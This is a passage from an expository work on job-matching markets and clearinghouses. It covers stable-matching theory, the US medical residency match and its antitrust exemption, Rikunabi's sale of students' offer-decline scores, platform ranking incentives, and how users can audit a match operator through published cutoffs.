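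### Would a lottery help?

One proposed remedy is for employers to choose at random among applicants whose scores are close to the cutoff. In the example with 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, the employers could hire the top 400 and fill the last 100 jobs by drawing lots among the next 200. Half of those 200 would still miss out each year, but with a new draw every year, only about six would miss out five years in a row, compared with 100 if the employers always followed the scores.

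A lottery would do little harm if the model couldn't reliably distinguish the 450th applicant from the 550th. But because the draw only includes applicants ranked close together, it does little about large errors. An excellent worker whom the model wrongly ranks 900th never enters it. A lottery doesn't remove bias either. If the model marks older people down, some who deserved a guaranteed job will have to enter the draw, and others who deserved a place in the draw will be left out.

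The effect of a lottery also depends on how it is run. Instead of drawing lots, each employer might add a small random amount to the shared score. With many employers this would change very little, for the same reason Peng and Garg give for the success of separate models. Nearly everyone would get one of the larger random amounts from some employer, so the people with the highest shared scores would still get the jobs, even when those scores were wrong. A vendor could instead make a single draw that applied to every employer. Research on school admissions suggests that this would give more people their first choice, but those who lost the draw would lose it at every employer that year.

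A lottery also adds no information about who would do the job well, and that information is the main benefit employers get from separate judgements. They could get some of it by giving people near the cutoff a second assessment based on different evidence, such as a work sample or a conversation with a manager. In the example, each employer would have to assess about 20 people for its last ten posts. To help the worker the model ranked 900th, it would also have to assess a few people from much further down the list.

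## Who controls the match, and can users check it?

A flawed screening model may exclude people by accident, but whoever runs a match can also favour people deliberately, and can do so while keeping the match stable. When the submitted lists allow several stable matches, workers and employers prefer different ones, so the operator can favour one side through the rule that selects among them.

In the small market with Dev, Eva, the bakery and the museum, the match depends on which side proposes. If the workers propose, Dev applies to the bakery and Eva to the museum, and both workers get their first choice. If the employers propose, the bakery makes an offer to Eva and the museum makes one to Dev. Each worker keeps the only offer they receive, so the employers get their first choices instead.

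Gale and Shapley proved that the proposing side always gets its best stable outcome. Suppose the workers propose, and the library rejects Ana in favour of Cleo, even though some other stable match would give Ana the library. Suppose this is also the first time in the run that an employer has rejected a worker it could have in a stable match. No employer Cleo could have in a stable match has rejected her yet, so she likes the library at least as much as any of them. In the match that gives Ana the library, Cleo would rather be at the library, and the library would rather have her than Ana. They are a blocking pair, so that match can't be stable. The receiving side gets its worst stable outcome.

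### Medical students object twice

Before the first real match, American medical students set up a national committee, led by Hardy Hendren of Harvard Medical School, and petitioned for a change to the trial rule. The organisers dropped the rule in 1951 as a result. Its replacement no longer penalised students for ambitious first choices, but it gave the hospitals their best stable match. Nobody could have objected in those terms at the time, because the theory of stable matching did not yet exist.

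By the mid-1990s the theory was well known, and students had a more precise complaint. The American Medical Student Association and the campaign group Public Citizen argued that the match favoured hospitals and that students could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In 1995 the match's board asked Alvin Roth to study the alternatives. He and Elliott Peranson, whose company supplied the match's software, developed a new algorithm in which applicants propose. It adds applicants one at a time and repairs blocking pairs as they appear, which helps it handle couples. The match first used it in 1998.

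When Roth and Peranson ran both versions on lists from earlier years, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different post. That was about 20 people in a match that filled roughly 20,000 posts a year, and not all of them did better with applicants proposing, because couples complicate the theory. The main benefit of the redesign was that the organisers could now truthfully tell single applicants that honest ranking was safe. The choice between versions could matter more in markets like the Israeli psychology match, where the same place was offered on different terms.

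### Posts that no stable rule will fill

Rural hospitals in the American match often had empty posts, and a different algorithm could not have sent them more doctors if it still produced a stable match. This follows from the rural hospitals theorem, which Roth proved in the 1980s. Every stable match employs the same workers and fills the same number of posts at each employer. An employer with unfilled posts gets exactly the same people in every stable match.

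The proof is short when each employer has one post. Anyone who has a job in another stable match also has one in the workers' best stable match, because she does at least as well there. The workers' best stable match is also the employers' worst, so any employer that fills its post in that match also fills it in the other one. Each match therefore fills at least as many posts as the other, so the totals are equal, and the same workers have jobs and the same posts are filled in both.

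Suppose a quarry joins the market with Dev and Eva, and both workers rank it last. The quarry stays empty whichever side proposes. It could raise its pay until somebody preferred it, or the government could reduce the number of posts elsewhere. A job board could instead stop showing Dev the bakery and the museum. He would then apply to the quarry, and the board could report that it had filled a difficult vacancy. An operator that controls what people see has much more power than one that can only choose between stable matches.

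### Revenue, quick hires or long-run value?

Private platforms use their power over matches for several purposes, which can conflict. Suppose a platform can recommend one of three vacancies to a nurse and earns a fee if she gets the job. Her gain is how much more the new job would be worth to her over a year than staying where she is.

| Vacancy | Chance of a hire | Fee | Nurse's gain if hired | Average fee | Average gain |
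|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ward | 40% | £1,000 | £1,000 | £400 | £400 |
| Care home | 60% | £500 | £1,500 | £300 | £900 |
| Clinic | 20% | £500 | £6,000 | £100 | £1,200 |

A platform might have three jobs it could recommend to a nurse. The private ward would bring the platform the most revenue, the care home is the most likely to result in a hire, and the clinic would be best for her. The platform could call any of them her "top match", and she couldn't prove the claim false.

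Recommendations also affect the people who are still looking. Ikegami (2026), in *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms*, studied a Japanese platform that fills temporary jobs for doctors, most lasting from a few hours to a few days. Doctors can search for jobs themselves, and the company's agents also recommend doctors to hospitals and clinics. Agents who want a quick commission have a reason to bring the most promising pairs together first. In Ikegami's model, this makes staying on the platform less valuable for everyone else, because the partners they meet later are less attractive and less likely to accept them. They lower their standards as a result. The recommendations that create the most value from today's matches therefore generally differ from those that make the platform most valuable to its users over time.

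The data cover 1,132 doctors and 2,446 posts in the region around Tokyo in December 2024. Of 3,898 introductions, 1,358 led to a contract. When doctors found the job themselves, they accepted it 98% of the time, while the hospitals and clinics accepted 41% of the doctors. When an agent made the introduction, the hospitals and clinics accepted 98% of the doctors, but the doctors accepted only 31% of the jobs.

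Ikegami then simulated the recommendations that would maximise long-run value, with each doctor seeing 40 posts on average. The study expresses that value in money as the pay cut that would keep a doctor as choosy as before if she had no future prospects on the platform. A larger cut means that those prospects are worth more to her. The median cut went from 85% under the existing system to 99% in the simulation. The equivalent measure for employers is a pay rise, and it went from 5% to 23%. The existing system had favoured nearby jobs, but the simulated one gave almost no weight to distance. The gains from being on the platform also varied more between posts in the simulation.

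Most of the improvement came from showing doctors more jobs. When Ikegami kept the number of jobs the same and changed only which ones doctors saw, the platform became less valuable than before, with medians of 26% for doctors and 1% for employers. The simulated system had to show about seven times as many jobs to match the real one. One likely reason is that doctors searching for themselves can use knowledge of their own tastes that the platform lacks. The study gives a sound theoretical reason to distrust a platform that measures its success by quick matches, but it is weak evidence that better ranking would fix the problem. It also doesn't model revenue, so it can't show how much revenue a platform would lose by putting its users first.

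### Selling the top of the list

Some platforms sell positions in the ranking. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a large online labour market where workers could bid for one of the top three places in an employer's list of applications, paying in "coins", the platform's own currency. Some employers saw the paid applications at the top with a label, others saw them at the top without a label, and a control group saw the usual order.

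The workers who paid were already stronger candidates. Even in the control group, where paying had no effect, their applications were about twice as likely to lead to a job. Getting the higher position and the label raised their chance of being hired by a further 41%, or 1.2 percentage points. About four-fifths of the increase came from the position and the rest from the label, which employers seem to have read as a sign of interest.

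Employers didn't hire detectably more people, so the workers who paid took jobs from those who didn't. The 2025 draft also found no detectable difference in how the hires turned out. In *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, an article for MIT, LaMontagne reports that employers who could see which applications were paid for were more likely to hire the same worker again. That finding may come from a later analysis, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

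LaMontagne describes a second experiment, in which workers could pay about 30 cents a week for a badge saying they were available. The badge had no effect on the ranking, but employers who could see it signed about 2.6% more contracts than those who couldn't. The platform's free availability label had become useless because 88.6% of workers claimed to have at least 30 hours a week to spare. The paid badge seems to have helped because it gave employers new information, whereas the paid positions mostly changed who got hired.

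In the unlabelled group, moving an application to the top without telling the employer raised the worker's chance of being hired by about a third. A platform could do the same for workers who bring it more revenue, and neither the employer nor the other applicants would know. An employer's personal agent might read every application and ignore their order, but Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by designing information that influences agents instead.

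### Rikunabi sells students' second thoughts

A platform can also harm its users by revealing their preferences to the other side of the market. Japanese companies recruit most new graduates at the same time each year, and a student may receive several offers and decline all but one. Rikunabi, one of the country's largest job sites for students, had about 800,000 members in each graduating year. In March 2018 its operator, Recruit Career, began selling employers predictions of how likely each applicant was to withdraw or decline an offer.

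Recruit Career described the service in *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding "Rikunabi DMP Follow"* (2019). For each client, it studied how the previous year's applicants had used Rikunabi before they withdrew or declined an offer. It then scored each current applicant from 0 to 1 by comparing their activity with that pattern. At first it sent the scores under the client's own ID numbers, without knowing the students' names, but from March 2019 it matched them by name. It scored 74,878 students and sent scores to 34 companies.

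The contracts barred clients from using the scores to select applicants, and Recruit Career said its sales staff checked this. Most of the clients that explained how they had used the scores said it was to keep in touch with applicants. But *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting* (Kudo, Arai and Ema, 2020) quotes a personnel manager who told the press that, between two equally good students, it was efficient to concentrate on the one with a 5% chance of declining an offer rather than the one with a 50% chance. There seems to be no public evidence of how many students lost an offer this way, or of how accurate the scores were.

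To see how a student could lose, suppose Mei and Nao have equally good records and a firm has one offer to make. Mei has a 5% chance of declining it. Nao has a 50% chance of also getting an offer from a firm she prefers, in which case she would decline this one. Neither has any other prospects.

Without the scores, the firm might as well toss a coin. Nao then has a 25% chance of getting no job, which happens if she loses the toss and her favourite firm also turns her down. With the scores, the firm always chooses Mei, and Nao's risk doubles to 50%. The firm gains because it is more likely to fill the post. Mei also gains an offer, but a firm that knows she will almost certainly accept has little reason to offer her more money.

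Nao's best defence would be to hide her interest in the other firm, perhaps by not reading about it on Rikunabi, because looking for a better job would count against her. By contrast, economists and doctors who send signals of interest choose which employers receive them, and no employer learns how an applicant ranks its rivals.

Deferred acceptance removes much of the demand for such scores. An employer loses nothing by ranking a student who goes elsewhere, because it can still match with the next person on its list. But, as in the Army's job market, applicants could no longer safely rank honestly if employers learned their preferences and marked down those who preferred a rival. Employers with few interviews to give would still be tempted to look at the scores.

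Regulators objected to both the lack of consent and the service itself. On August 26, 2019, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had passed on 7,983 students' data without their consent, after failing to update its privacy policy on some screens, and that the policy's explanation was unclear. In September, the Tokyo labour bureau found that the service had broken the Employment Security Act (Recruit Holdings, *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd*, 2019). In December, the commission also took action against Recruit, the operator's parent company, which had used the service as a client. Recruit Holdings acknowledged in *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019) that Recruit had not properly told its own applicants how it would use their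 data.

The labour ministry went further in notices to the recruitment industry, which the Tokyo lawyer Koichi Shiraishi quotes in *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い* (2026), an article on applicants' personal data. The ministry warned that secretly telling employers about students' interest in other firms before the hiring decision would weaken the students' position and discourage them from exploring other jobs. It added that consent would not automatically solve the problem, since students may feel unable to refuse, and told the industry to stop offering such services. The same reasoning applies to Nao, who would be no better off for having ticked a consent box.

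### Catching an operator that cheats

Students could not have discovered the scores from their own results. The service ended after the privacy commission questioned the company in July 2019 and the newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun first reported the story on August 1. Economists have looked for rules that would let participants catch a dishonest operator without help from a regulator or the press.

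In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a rule credible if the operator can't gain by breaking it in a way that no single participant could detect. Suppose a platform sells its top position to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 40 and 15 coins, the winner should pay 15. But the platform could invent a rival bid of 39 and charge 39, and the winner, who sees only her own bid, couldn't tell. Akbarpour and Li proved that no revenue-maximising auction can be credible, make honest bidding safe and collect all the bids at once. An open auction with rising bids can do the first two, but it takes longer.

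A match operator can cheat in a similar way. Suppose a hospital has three posts and a nearby hospice has one. Four applicants all rank the hospital first, and both employers rank applicants by the same test score. The operator secretly swaps two of the applicants.

| Applicant | Score | Correct result | Altered result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 91 | Hospital | Hospital |
| Hugo | 84 | Hospital | Hospital |
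| Iris | 78 | Hospital | Hospice |
| Jon | 65 | Hospice | Hospital |

Iris knows only her own score and result, so for all she can tell, three people scored higher. Gita and Hugo notice nothing, and Jon has no reason to complain.

Now suppose the operator has to publish each employer's cutoff, the lowest score at which it filled a place. The hospital's cutoff should be 78, but with Jon there it is 65. Iris can see that she scored above 65 and didn't get in, so something has gone wrong. Any applicant can make the same check, because a stable match places her with the first employer on her list whose cutoff she meets.

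The operator could try to hide the swap by publishing a false cutoff of 84. Iris would then see nothing wrong, and Jon would know he had got in with 65 but would probably keep quiet. The hospital could expose the lie if it knew the scores of the people it received. Cutoffs therefore work better when both employers and applicants check them.

Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan have studied this problem in school admissions. They distinguish between checking that the operator calculated a result correctly and checking that it used the promised rule. Cutoffs can make the first check possible without revealing anyone else's preferences. For the second, they combine cutoffs with a procedure that collects choices in stages and gives applicants information along the way that they can compare with the final result. A laboratory experiment supported both remedies.

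The market with Dev and Eva shows why users can't check a match from cutoffs alone. Suppose the operator promises that workers will propose but secretly lets the employers do so. The bakery gets Eva and the museum gets Dev, and each employer's cutoff is the top place on its list. Dev is second on the bakery's list, below its cutoff, so his result looks correct. If he and Eva compare notes, they will find that both would like to swap. This doesn't prove that the operator broke its promise, because Ana and Cleo in the opening example would also like to swap after an honest run with the workers proposing. To expose the operator, Dev and Eva would need the employers' lists too.

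Aram Grigoryan and Markus Möller measure a matching rule's auditability by how many participants must pool what they know to detect that the operator has broken its promise. They find that this number differs greatly between well-known rules. When only a large group could detect a breach, an outside auditor could rerun the match from the stored lists, as long as participants could confirm that those were the lists they had submitted.

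AI scoring makes the checks harder. Iris can use the hospital's cutoff to check her result only if the operator fixed her score before the match and she knows what it was. If a screening model produces the score in private, the operator could lower hers to 60 and publish a cutoff that looks fair. Even if the operator leaves her score at 78, it might be a poor estimate of her ability, and the cutoff can't reveal that. Many ordinary vacancies also have only one opening, so publishing a cutoff would reveal the score of whoever got the job.

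Recommenders are even harder to check because they rarely promise to follow a particular rule. The nurse who sees the private ward first has no published result to compare that order with. Testing whether fees affect the order would require an experiment like the one on paid placement, and usually only the platform can run one.

### When disclosure puts people off

A platform that is open about using AI may lose users. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI had matched them with a job than among those told that a person had made the match or told nothing about its source.

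*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023) gives more detail about what appears to be an earlier version of the same study. In it, 4,534 students at one American university received emails inviting them to apply for short-term projects. Employers had chosen keywords and software had found students whose LinkedIn profiles contained them, so the researchers could truthfully credit either the employer or an algorithm. Mentioning the algorithm cut the share who clicked the link by 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 8.2%. Mentioning the employer made almost no difference. Clicking a link takes much less commitment than applying, and these were small jobs, so the effect on people looking for permanent work might be different.

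The students may have disliked AI, or they may have reasoned that software can invite far more people than a busy manager can. If they were avoiding a crowded vacancy, disclosure helped them use their time better, and the lower response was no loss to them. The two versions of the study suggest different explanations. In the 2023 draft, the drop came mainly from students outside science and technology, which suggested distrust of an unfamiliar method. According to the later abstract, the responses most consistent with reasoning about competition and match quality were strongest among students with a technical background.

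A platform that discloses its use of AI while its rivals keep quiet could lose applicants to them, even if its matches are just as good. It could reduce that risk by telling applicants more. A student told only that an algorithm was used has to guess her chances, but she could judge them for herself if she also knew that the software had invited 20 people and what it had looked for in their profiles.

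## Does a central match hold down pay, and would competition law allow an AI one?

Whoever runs a match also decides whether employers can compete on pay during it. Hospitals in the American doctors' match announce their salaries before anyone submits a ranking, and they can't raise an offer to attract a particular applicant. Critics have argued for more than twenty years that this keeps young doctors' pay down.

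The law professor Eric Posner (2025), in *Matching Markets and Labor Monopsony*, gives an example in which programmes A and B both pay $60,000. Anne ranks A first for its location and training, A ranks her first, and the match sends her there. She would have chosen B for $70,000, and B would have paid it, but a ranked list doesn't record that. Similarly, Bob prefers B but would move to A for an extra $10,000, and A can't attract him by offering it. Both programmes therefore have less reason to raise pay.

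### What one posted salary does to pay

Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin modelled this in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006). A small version of their model has three hospitals with one post each and three doctors, whom every hospital ranks in the same order. The doctors care only about money and won't work for less than $50,000. To each of the two city hospitals, the middle doctor is worth $20,000 a year more than the weakest, and the strongest is worth $20,000 more than the middle one. To the rural hospital, each of these differences is worth $10,000.

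Suppose first that hospitals can bid for individuals. The weakest doctor goes to the rural hospital for $50,000. The middle doctor must get $60,000, because the rural hospital would pay up to that much to hire her instead. The strongest must get $80,000, because the city hospital that hired the middle doctor would pay up to $20,000 more to have the strongest instead. These are the lowest salaries that competition allows.

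Now suppose each hospital has to post a single salary before it knows which doctor it will get. The strongest doctor takes the best-paid job and the middle doctor takes the second-best-paid. If one city hospital's salary were predictable, the other could beat it by a dollar, so each does best to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the rural hospital posts $50,000 and each city hospital picks a figure at random between $50,000 and $70,000. Every figure in that range is equally good for a city hospital. Just above $50,000, it gets the middle doctor, worth $20,000 more than the weakest, for almost no extra pay. At $70,000, it gets the strongest doctor, worth $40,000 more than the weakest, for $20,000 in extra pay.

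| Doctor | Pay with individual bids | Average pay with posted salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | $80,000 | $63,333 |
| Middle | $60,000 | $56,667 |
| Weakest | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Total pay falls by $20,000, all of which goes to the city hospitals, and the strongest doctor bears most of the loss. Unlike a bid made to her by name, a higher posted salary must be paid whichever doctor the hospital gets. In Bulow and Levin's general model, too, pay falls, salaries bunch together and the best doctors lose most.

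Pay in the example would fall in the same way without a clearinghouse if each hospital posted one salary and refused to negotiate, so the result does not depend on deferred acceptance.

### Is the match to blame?

Fuhito Kojima replied in 2007 that the result need not hold when hospitals have several posts. Suppose a city hospital has two posts and a rural hospital has one, and the market has one strong doctor and two ordinary ones. The strong doctor is worth $40,000 more than an ordinary one to the city hospital and $10,000 more to the rural one. With individual bids, the lowest competitive salaries are $60,000 for her and $50,000 for each of the others, or $160,000 in all. With posted salaries, the total averages $162,500, because the city hospital has to pay both its recruits more to attract the strong one. The strong doctor still earns less than she would with individual bids, but the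 other two together gain more than she loses.

Muriel Niederle questioned the rules in Bulow and Levin's model. The doctors' match lets a programme pass an unfilled place to another programme, so a hospital can in effect list several contracts for one post and say which it wants to fill first. Niederle showed that contracts ordered in this way can restore competitive pay in the model, but hospitals would have to want to use them.

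Niederle and Roth also compared pay in medical fellowships and found no sign that specialties with a match paid less than those without one. This is the most direct evidence that a match does not hold down pay. But if a hospital pays all its trainees on the same scale, a match that covers most of them could also hold down pay in the few specialties that hire without a match.

Nikhil Agarwal's *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015) offers another explanation for low pay, which is that residents accept lower salaries in exchange for training that will help their careers. If a doctor would take $60,000 at a famous hospital over $85,000 at an ordinary one, the famous hospital can pay her $25,000 less even in an open market. Agarwal estimated family-medicine residents' preferences from where they had matched, then simulated competitive salaries. The simulated salaries were still below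 the value of the residents' work, especially at the most desirable programmes, because those programmes had few places. Low pay therefore doesn't prove that the match suppresses salaries, though the simulation depends on how the model represents residents' preferences.

Nobody disputes that residents are cheap to employ. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), an interim staff report, first-year residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, less after inflation than in 1971. When the University of New Mexico lost its eight neurosurgery residents, it replaced them with 23 nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff, at five times the cost. The middle half of first-year residents' salaries nationwide spanned only $9,000, compared with more than $39,000 for nurse practitioners.

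The match existed throughout the period since 1971, so it can't explain the fall on its own. The uniformity of pay is more suspicious, but over 95% of hospitals choose to pay all new residents the same salary. According to an account in the same report, Stanford's orthopaedic surgeons asked to pay more to attract an outstanding candidate, and Stanford refused because everyone had to be on its set scale. The hospital's own policy blocked that offer, although a hospital can keep such a policy more easily when applicants can't bring it a rival's offer.

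Posner adds $46,713 a year to internal-medicine residents' pay for the value of their training and still finds them about $98,000 behind first-year physicians. Some of that gap must exist because physicians can practise without supervision. Posner also cites a source saying that the economist Orley Ashenfelter put the match's effect at $40,000 a year, but notes that the public version of Ashenfelter's expert report doesn't include that estimate.

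### Is early hiring a sign of employer power?

The legal scholar George Priest argued in 2010 that economists had misread the history of the match. He thought hospitals made ever earlier offers because they had a monopsony, meaning enough power as buyers of labour to keep pay low. A hospital that wanted a good student but wouldn't raise her salary could offer her a guaranteed job early instead. On this view, early offers were a useful way of cheating on a cartel, and the match helped the cartel by stopping them.

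Alvin Roth replied in 2012 that law firms recruit students long before graduation, even though Priest regarded their market as competitive. Posner thinks this example helps Priest more than Roth, because big law firms follow the salaries set by one leading firm, Cravath. Firms can lawfully copy a rival's pay without agreeing to, but the common salary still leaves them competing on how early they recruit.

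Yet Posner also rejects Priest's general claim. An employer that hires early removes a candidate from the later market in which everyone else is waiting to hire, so early hiring can do harm even where nobody has rigged pay. Stock exchanges have trading hours for a similar reason. Posner thinks Roth was right that a market may need enforceable rules, but too quick to dismiss the danger that they also help employers collude. Neither side has shown whether a match or an open market would be more efficient for residents.

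Other evidence is mixed too. In Kagel and Roth's laboratory markets, firms hired early without any cartel, but they couldn't change what they paid, so the experiment didn't test whether flexible pay would have prevented early hiring. The House report quotes the historian Kenneth Ludmerer on hospitals that competed on pay before the match, such as Jefferson Medical College, which repeatedly raised its salaries to keep up with other Philadelphia hospitals. This suggests there was some pay competition for the match to suppress, but it also weakens Priest's explanation of early hiring, which assumes that pay was largely fixed.

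Posner's most useful point for other markets is that employers usually set up the match, through an association, and use it every year, while most workers use it once. Law schools want their graduates to earn more because that attracts students, but medical schools have mixed interests because they are often tied to hospitals that pay residents. Posner also has a stake in the argument, having joined a class action in 2025 against the organisations behind a match for vets.

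### The lawsuit and the exemption

In May 2002 Paul Jung and two other doctors sued the organisations behind the residency match and a group of hospitals. In *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges*, they alleged a conspiracy to hold down pay in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. They objected to the match's rules and to a survey that let hospitals see one another's salaries. In February 2004 a federal court let the case proceed against most of the defendants. It had not yet weighed any evidence, and ruled only that the allegations, if true, would break the law.

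Hospitals and medical schools lobbied Congress, which two months later passed a provision in an unrelated pensions bill. The provision says that running or joining a residency match doesn't breach antitrust law, and it stops plaintiffs from using participation in a match as evidence of a conspiracy. It applied to cases already under way, so the court dismissed the suit that August. The judge sympathised with the doctors, who had won a significant victory only to find that "Congress now has snatched it away". It is still illegal for residency programmes to agree on what they will pay. No court has decided whether the match lowers pay.

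A House Judiciary subcommittee reopened the question of the match's antitrust exemption in March 2025 and held a hearing on May 14. Witnesses disagreed about whether to repeal the exemption or reform the match, and some warned of disorder without the match, according to *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*. That article comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), the lead defendant in the Jung case.

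The committee's staff published their interim report on March 27, 2026, after collecting 1,580 documents and interviewing two doctors. They call the match a monopoly and want Congress to consider repeal. One of their main targets is the "All In" rule, which the match's organisers announced in 2011 and introduced in 2013. Under the rule, a programme that uses the match must offer all its eligible posts through that or another national match. Before the rule, more than a third of programmes in the specialties concerned offered some posts outside the match, and one resident in seven found a post that way. Within two years of the rule's introduction, the number of posts in the match rose by more than 2,800, or nearly 11%. The staff say hospitals can't do without the match's applicants, so the rule removes their main alternative.

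The NRMP, which runs the match, had already answered the inquiry in a letter that December (NRMP, 2025). It says it neither sets pay nor prevents applicants from negotiating, and that federal funding and the number of posts do more to determine salaries. It also argues that the exemption is narrow, and that repealing it would bring back costly and chaotic recruitment without raising pay.

The two sides disagree less about negotiation than they seem to. The House Judiciary Committee staff accept that the rules don't expressly forbid applicants to discuss pay. They object that no applicant can get a firm offer to bargain with before the match, and that the result then binds her. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026) goes further than the House report, claiming that residents are "prohibited from negotiating salary".

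Lee's office also says that about 20% of American medical graduates fail to get a residency each year, but NRMP reports that about 98% of final-year students at American medical schools found a place in 2025. The 20% figure is close to the share of all registered applicants, including graduates of foreign schools, who went without a place. The House report blames the match for worsening the shortage of doctors, but 99.4% of the match's 43,237 posts were filled that year, so assigning doctors to them differently could hardly have trained many more. Low pay might still discourage people from studying medicine, but that effect would be much slower.

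Representative Victoria Spartz introduced the *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2025) on April 24, 2025, and Lee introduced a Senate bill with the same title on April 16, 2026. Both would repeal the exemption but leave the match running, so its organisers would have to defend it in court if sued. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup still showed the House bill in committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk's page on the Senate bill showed no progress by the end of August. There seems to be no record of a vote on either since then, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

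### Matches that include pay

A match can take pay into account. Posner suggests that the court in the Jung case might have ordered the organisers to let applicants submit salary conditions with their rankings.

Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford had already worked out a way to do this in 1982. Their paper *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* turned deferred acceptance into a kind of auction. Employers start with low pay offers, and each worker provisionally holds the best one. A rejected employer can offer that worker a little more or try somebody else.

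In the market with three hospitals, all three start by offering the strongest doctor $50,000. Once she costs $10,000 more than the middle doctor, the rural hospital drops out and bids for the middle doctor. The city hospitals keep bidding for the strongest until she costs $20,000 more than the middle doctor, when one of them switches and pushes the middle doctor's pay up to $60,000. The rural hospital then settles for the weakest. Because the middle doctor now costs more, the city hospitals bid for the strongest again and her pay rises to about $80,000, at which point the auction has reached the competitive salaries.

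Crawford later proposed a flexible-salary match for doctors, in which hospitals and doctors rank combinations of partner and salary. For example, programme B could list Anne at both $60,000 and $70,000. Anne could rank B at $70,000 first, A at $60,000 second and B at $60,000 third. An algorithm much like the existing one would then match her with B at $70,000. Hospitals that preferred a single pay scale could still list everyone at the same salary.

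Such designs work less well when an employer needs a particular team. Bikhchandani and Mishra (2026), in *Strategy-proof and Efficient Job Matching with Participation Constraints*, study a rule that gives workers no reason to lie about the lowest pay they would accept for each job. Suppose a firm earns 10 if it hires two workers and nothing if it hires only one. The first would do the job for 3 and the second for 4. The rule pays each worker 10 minus the other's figure, so the first gets 6 and the second gets 7. Neither can raise her pay by exaggerating, because her pay depends only on what the other reports, and if she asks for too much she loses the job. However, the firm pays a total of 13 for work worth 10.

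The firm loses money because each worker is indispensable, and the rule pays each as if she alone had made the difference. Bikhchandani and Mishra prove that firms are guaranteed not to lose money only if a team is worth at least the sum of what each member adds to it. Each extra worker must also add no more to a large team than to a smaller one, or a firm may prefer to dismiss some of its recruits. Stability requires a still stronger condition, which Kelso and Crawford called gross substitutes. If one worker's pay rises, the firm must still want to hire any other worker it wanted before whose pay has stayed the same.

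Many real teams fail that last test. A clinic that can no longer afford a surgeon may not want the anaesthetist either. The rule also assumes the organiser knows what every worker is worth to every firm, but in an open market firms would have good reason to understate it. Bikhchandani and Mishra think their weaker conditions are most useful inside a single organisation, such as a school district that assigns teachers and can stop schools from poaching one another's staff.

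### A private matchmaker without an exemption

The 2004 exemption covers matches for medical residencies and fellowships, whoever runs them. An AI company that matched nurses, drivers or office workers would have no such protection in the United States.

Some of the law an AI match would face is settled. Employers can't agree to fix pay, and they can't avoid the ban by working through a central body, as the House report points out. A company that organises such an agreement can be liable too. Employers that copy one another's pay without an agreement usually break no law. It is also legal for a company to become dominant because people prefer its service, but it can break the law by shutting out rivals.

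A match itself is harder to classify. The House report stresses that agreements that interfere with pay can be illegal without any inquiry into their effects. Posner thinks the doctors' match was probably not in that category, because it helped people find jobs as well as limiting competition. If so, a court would have to weigh its benefits against its harm to workers. Pharmacists sued over their residency match in 2025, as vets did over theirs, and rulings on the merits in those cases would be a better guide than the unfinished Jung case. No court seems to have ruled on an AI job match, so we can only infer how these principles would apply to one.

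Shared pay recommendations look the most dangerous. Suppose an AI matchmaker advises all three hospitals in the earlier example to post $50,000, and doctors choose the city when pay is equal. The doctors' total pay drops to $150,000, from $170,000 with posted salaries and $190,000 with individual bids. Each city hospital's average gain rises from $20,000 to $30,000. But either city hospital could secure the strongest doctor by offering one dollar more, so the hospitals would keep to the advice only if they let the software set their pay or trusted one another to follow it. Given evidence of such an understanding, a court could treat the recommendation as an illegal agreement. A matchmaker would run less legal risk if it used public figures, showed them to workers too and left each employer to set its own pay.

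An AI matchmaker might also want a rule like All In, which would let it claim to offer every vacancy at a participating employer. The rule would help protect the match, which can collapse when employers withdraw posts to fill them early, as the gastroenterologists' programmes did. But a court could ask whether a less restrictive rule would be enough. From 1972 until All In, the doctors' match required participating hospitals to use it when hiring final-year students at American medical schools, but not when hiring other applicants, and it survived. An AI matchmaker could require employers to use the match to fill any posts they enter in it, but let them advertise other posts elsewhere.

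Size could protect a matchmaker from competition even without an exclusive rule. Workers go where the vacancies are and employers go where the workers are, so a cheaper rival may attract neither. A doctor has made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against AAMC, which runs the main application service for residencies. Law360's *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says* reports her allegation that AAMC has an unlawful monopoly and overcharges applicants. The House report puts typical application and ranking fees at $610, of which $540 goes to the application service.

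The service does have a competitor, ResidencyCAS. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, relays a report that Thalamus, a software company that works with AAMC, sued the firm behind ResidencyCAS in July 2026. Thalamus alleges that a doctor who helped launch ResidencyCAS broke a confidentiality agreement. Both suits concern applications rather than the match itself, and the allegations in them are not proof.

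An AI matchmaker could be harder to leave than an application service, because it would also hold what it had learned about each user. A worker who had spent two years teaching it which jobs she would accept would have to start again with a rival. Employers would lose their records of past hires. American competition law doesn't generally require a company to help its customers switch, so a right to take that information elsewhere would probably have to come from a contract or a new statute.

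## How do clearinghouses fail in operation?

A clearinghouse with sound rules and an honest operator can still give people the wrong jobs if its data are wrong. This has happened several times to British doctors, because the National Health Service (NHS) fills many of its training posts through national schemes. The errors have usually come from a form, a scanner or a spreadsheet, before the matching rule ran.

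### A national system that lasted one season

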